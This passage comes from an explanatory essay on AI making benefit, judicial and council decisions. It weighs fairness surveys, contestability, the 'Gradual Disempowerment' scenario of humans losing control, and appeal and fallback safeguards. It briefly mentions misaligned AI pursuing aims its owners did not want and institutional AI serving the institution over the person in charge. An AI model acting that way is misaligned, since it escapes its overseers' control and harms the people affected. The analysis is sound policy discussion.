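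This is fairly good evidence that people want more than accuracy, but the flat result has other possible explanations. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may have doubted whether a review would work in a system that made so many mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and reviews cost the applicants nothing.

Studies that directly measure perceived fairness have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which applicants rated fully algorithmic hiring as less fair than hiring with a human involved, and another from the same year, about loans, in which adding a human supervisor made no difference. People may see a supervisor as less important than someone who makes the decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American study in which people generally preferred human judges to AI, but racial and ethnic minorities were more approving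 of AI judges than the majority was. Someone who expects a human judge to be prejudiced has an obvious reason to be more open to an AI judge.

Surveys can't settle what people are owed, since what people want can differ from what they have a right to. But the legitimacy argument also has a practical weakness, because it requires an official who can give reasons and change the outcome. A caseworker who approves 98 out of 100 suggestions without reading the files does neither, so by the argument's own standard her involvement adds no legitimacy.

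### What if nobody agrees on the right answer?

Guo and colleagues' calculation needs a correct answer to every question, and in the car park case nobody has one. If the agents matched council officials' past labels 95 percent of the time, they would be accurate about the officials' habits, but that wouldn't help a resident who thinks the officials have misunderstood the trouble all along.

Defenders of contestability argue that accuracy requires an agreed standard, and that in matters of interpretation people disagree about the standard itself. A high score for an AI can't settle that disagreement, because someone had to choose the standard before the AI could be scored.

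A study of judges shows how this can happen even where there are written rules. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. The human judges were more easily swayed by "legally irrelevant" factors, which could show either their fallibility or their wisdom, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

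Posner and Saran lean towards seeing wisdom in judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They count this ability as a strength in a passage quoted by Norton, an American bankruptcy judge. They also note that GPT-4o decided much as law students had. A reader who thinks sympathy has no place in an appeal would draw the opposite conclusion from the same results.

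Benefit claims are less open to interpretation, but two equally accurate programs can still make different mistakes. If each gets 95 claims in 100 right, one might wrongly refuse four people and wrongly pay one, while the other wrongly refuses one and wrongly pays four. Choosing between them means deciding whether it is worse to leave an eligible person without money or to pay an ineligible one.

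People could misuse this argument by calling any question interpretive to avoid having their work measured. But some questions are factual, such as whether a heart sound is abnormal or when the youth club closed. Even a dispute about meaning usually contains factual questions, which an AI could answer better than the people arguing. So the argument supports including people only in the question that is actually in dispute, and only those who have something to say about it. It doesn't support having an uninvolved official sign off on the result.

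### What if institutions stop needing people?

The third argument concerns what happens when thousands of organisations each make the sensible choice to use the better judge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies this way without any AI trying to seize power. They reason as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
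2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread from one system to another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying.
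6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

States are the clearest example. A government needs taxpayers, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. It also needs officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded by oil and other rents and depend less on their citizens. Such a state might still hold elections, but it would lose less by ignoring the results.

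This outcome could happen even if nobody wants it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output fitted human values less well.

People also cannot count on one system to correct another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that solves the economic problem, but it makes people dependent on the state for their living at the same time that the state stops needing them.

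**Who would lose power?** *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson (not the philosopher of the triangle), gives the most detailed reply. He argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who will be people. That could leave most people powerless and a few extremely powerful, which is bad but isn't the disempowerment of everyone. He doesn't see why the few would lose control as well, unless their AI systems were misaligned, pursuing aims their owners didn't want. With truthful AI advisers, they would see the danger coming and could cooperate to avoid it.

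Kulveit answers that ownership depends on a state to enforce it, and that an institution's AI may serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. He compares this to the British government, which does much in the name of a king who has little say in it. Another commenter objected that kings lost their power through revolts and at least two executions, not quietly. A third, writing on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas someone living entirely on assets might. That is a good reason to worry about most people, but it doesn't explain how the most powerful would lose control. On that point, Tom Davidson's argument is stronger.

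He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett goes further and suggests that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, and most people don't regret it. But the aristocracy's power went to other people, who could use it for their own benefit, so the comparison is much weaker if human power goes to systems that serve nobody.

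Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that such scenarios contain feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, and show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people would notice, disagree about what was happening and organise. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the slide as inevitable. However, Kulveit and colleagues can answer that resistance works because institutions depend on people, and that this dependence is disappearing. For example, a strike by caseworkers puts pressure on an agency only if the agency needs them.

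If the benefits office stopped reviewing claims, it would make almost no difference to who governs the country. The same is true of each office on its own, which is why the drift would be hard to stop. Keeping caseworkers to sign decisions wouldn't do much to stop it either, because the agency could work without their signatures. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to be mostly stopgaps, since the more such a rule costs, the more reason organisations have to avoid it.

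### Could people set the rules and hear the appeals?

One compromise is to let AI decide individual cases while people set the aims, define the categories and hear appeals. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) defends a version of this for American government. It argues that AI is well suited to benefit claims, where officials apply fairly definite criteria to many cases. Sampled decisions and appeals would show how often the AI was wrong, and the AI could write each claimant an explanation. People should still make choices such as how to weigh a drug's safety against patients' access to it. Letting AI make these choices risks "values laundering", in which a political choice passes for a neutral calculation.

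According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), British law now permits solely automated decisions by default if they don't use special categories of personal data, such as health records. Its safeguards resemble those in the GDPR and include a right to human intervention. Critics say the law is ambiguous and encourages token human involvement.

The compromise meets part of the demand for legitimacy. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the right to a review and the right to ask for a human from the start were together worth 28.5 points, slightly more than a human decision for everyone. That total assumes the two effects can be added, but it suggests that many people might accept an automated decision if they could get out of it.

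In practice, people may not be able to get out of a decision made by software. Suppose the software refuses 20,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the wrongly refused claimants appeals, and appeal officers correct 80 percent of those cases, then 160 people get their money and 1,840 don't. These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. A claimant with three jobs may not have time to appeal, and the agency could mistake her silence for satisfaction. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes how procedures for influencing American agencies came to favour those with the money and experience to use them.

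The agency could look for mistakes without waiting for appeals. Each year, caseworkers could reconsider 500 randomly chosen refusals from scratch. If 50 turned out to be wrong, the agency could estimate the error rate among refusals at 10 percent, give or take about 2.6 percentage points, and search the other refusals for the same faults. Both caseworkers and appeal officers would need time to interview claimants and collect documents. If they only reread the form, they would judge less accurately than the AI, and their corrections could introduce new mistakes.

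An appeal also has to be able to change the rules. Suppose the agency's list of good reasons for leaving a job omits caring for a sick parent. An officer who can only check whether the software applied the list correctly will confirm the refusal, and the claimant will have had a hearing but no say in what counts as a good reason. If claimants help write the list and successful appeals can add to it, claimants have more influence than they had when a caseworker signed the decision.

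People could still lose the ability to use that influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that giving people ways to contest decisions is not enough. It predicts that institutions will treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until nobody has the expertise to contest anything. This forecast assumes far more capable AI, so it is not evidence about benefits offices. Even so, an appeal officer who has never decided an ordinary claim would struggle to recognise an unusual one, and caseworkers who handle the yearly sample would at least stay in practice.

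*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a useful test of whether people could take the work back in practice, not only in principle. It recommends fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions. To check this, the agency could run one district without the software for a month each year. If claims piled up and nobody knew how to assess irregular earnings, its legal right to switch the software off would be of little use.

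The council has less to gain from this division of labour than a benefits office, which can define once what counts as a good reason for leaving a job and then apply that definition to thousands of claims. In the car park case, defining the category is most of the decision, so once the residents had done that, the agents would have little left to do except sort 400 letters.
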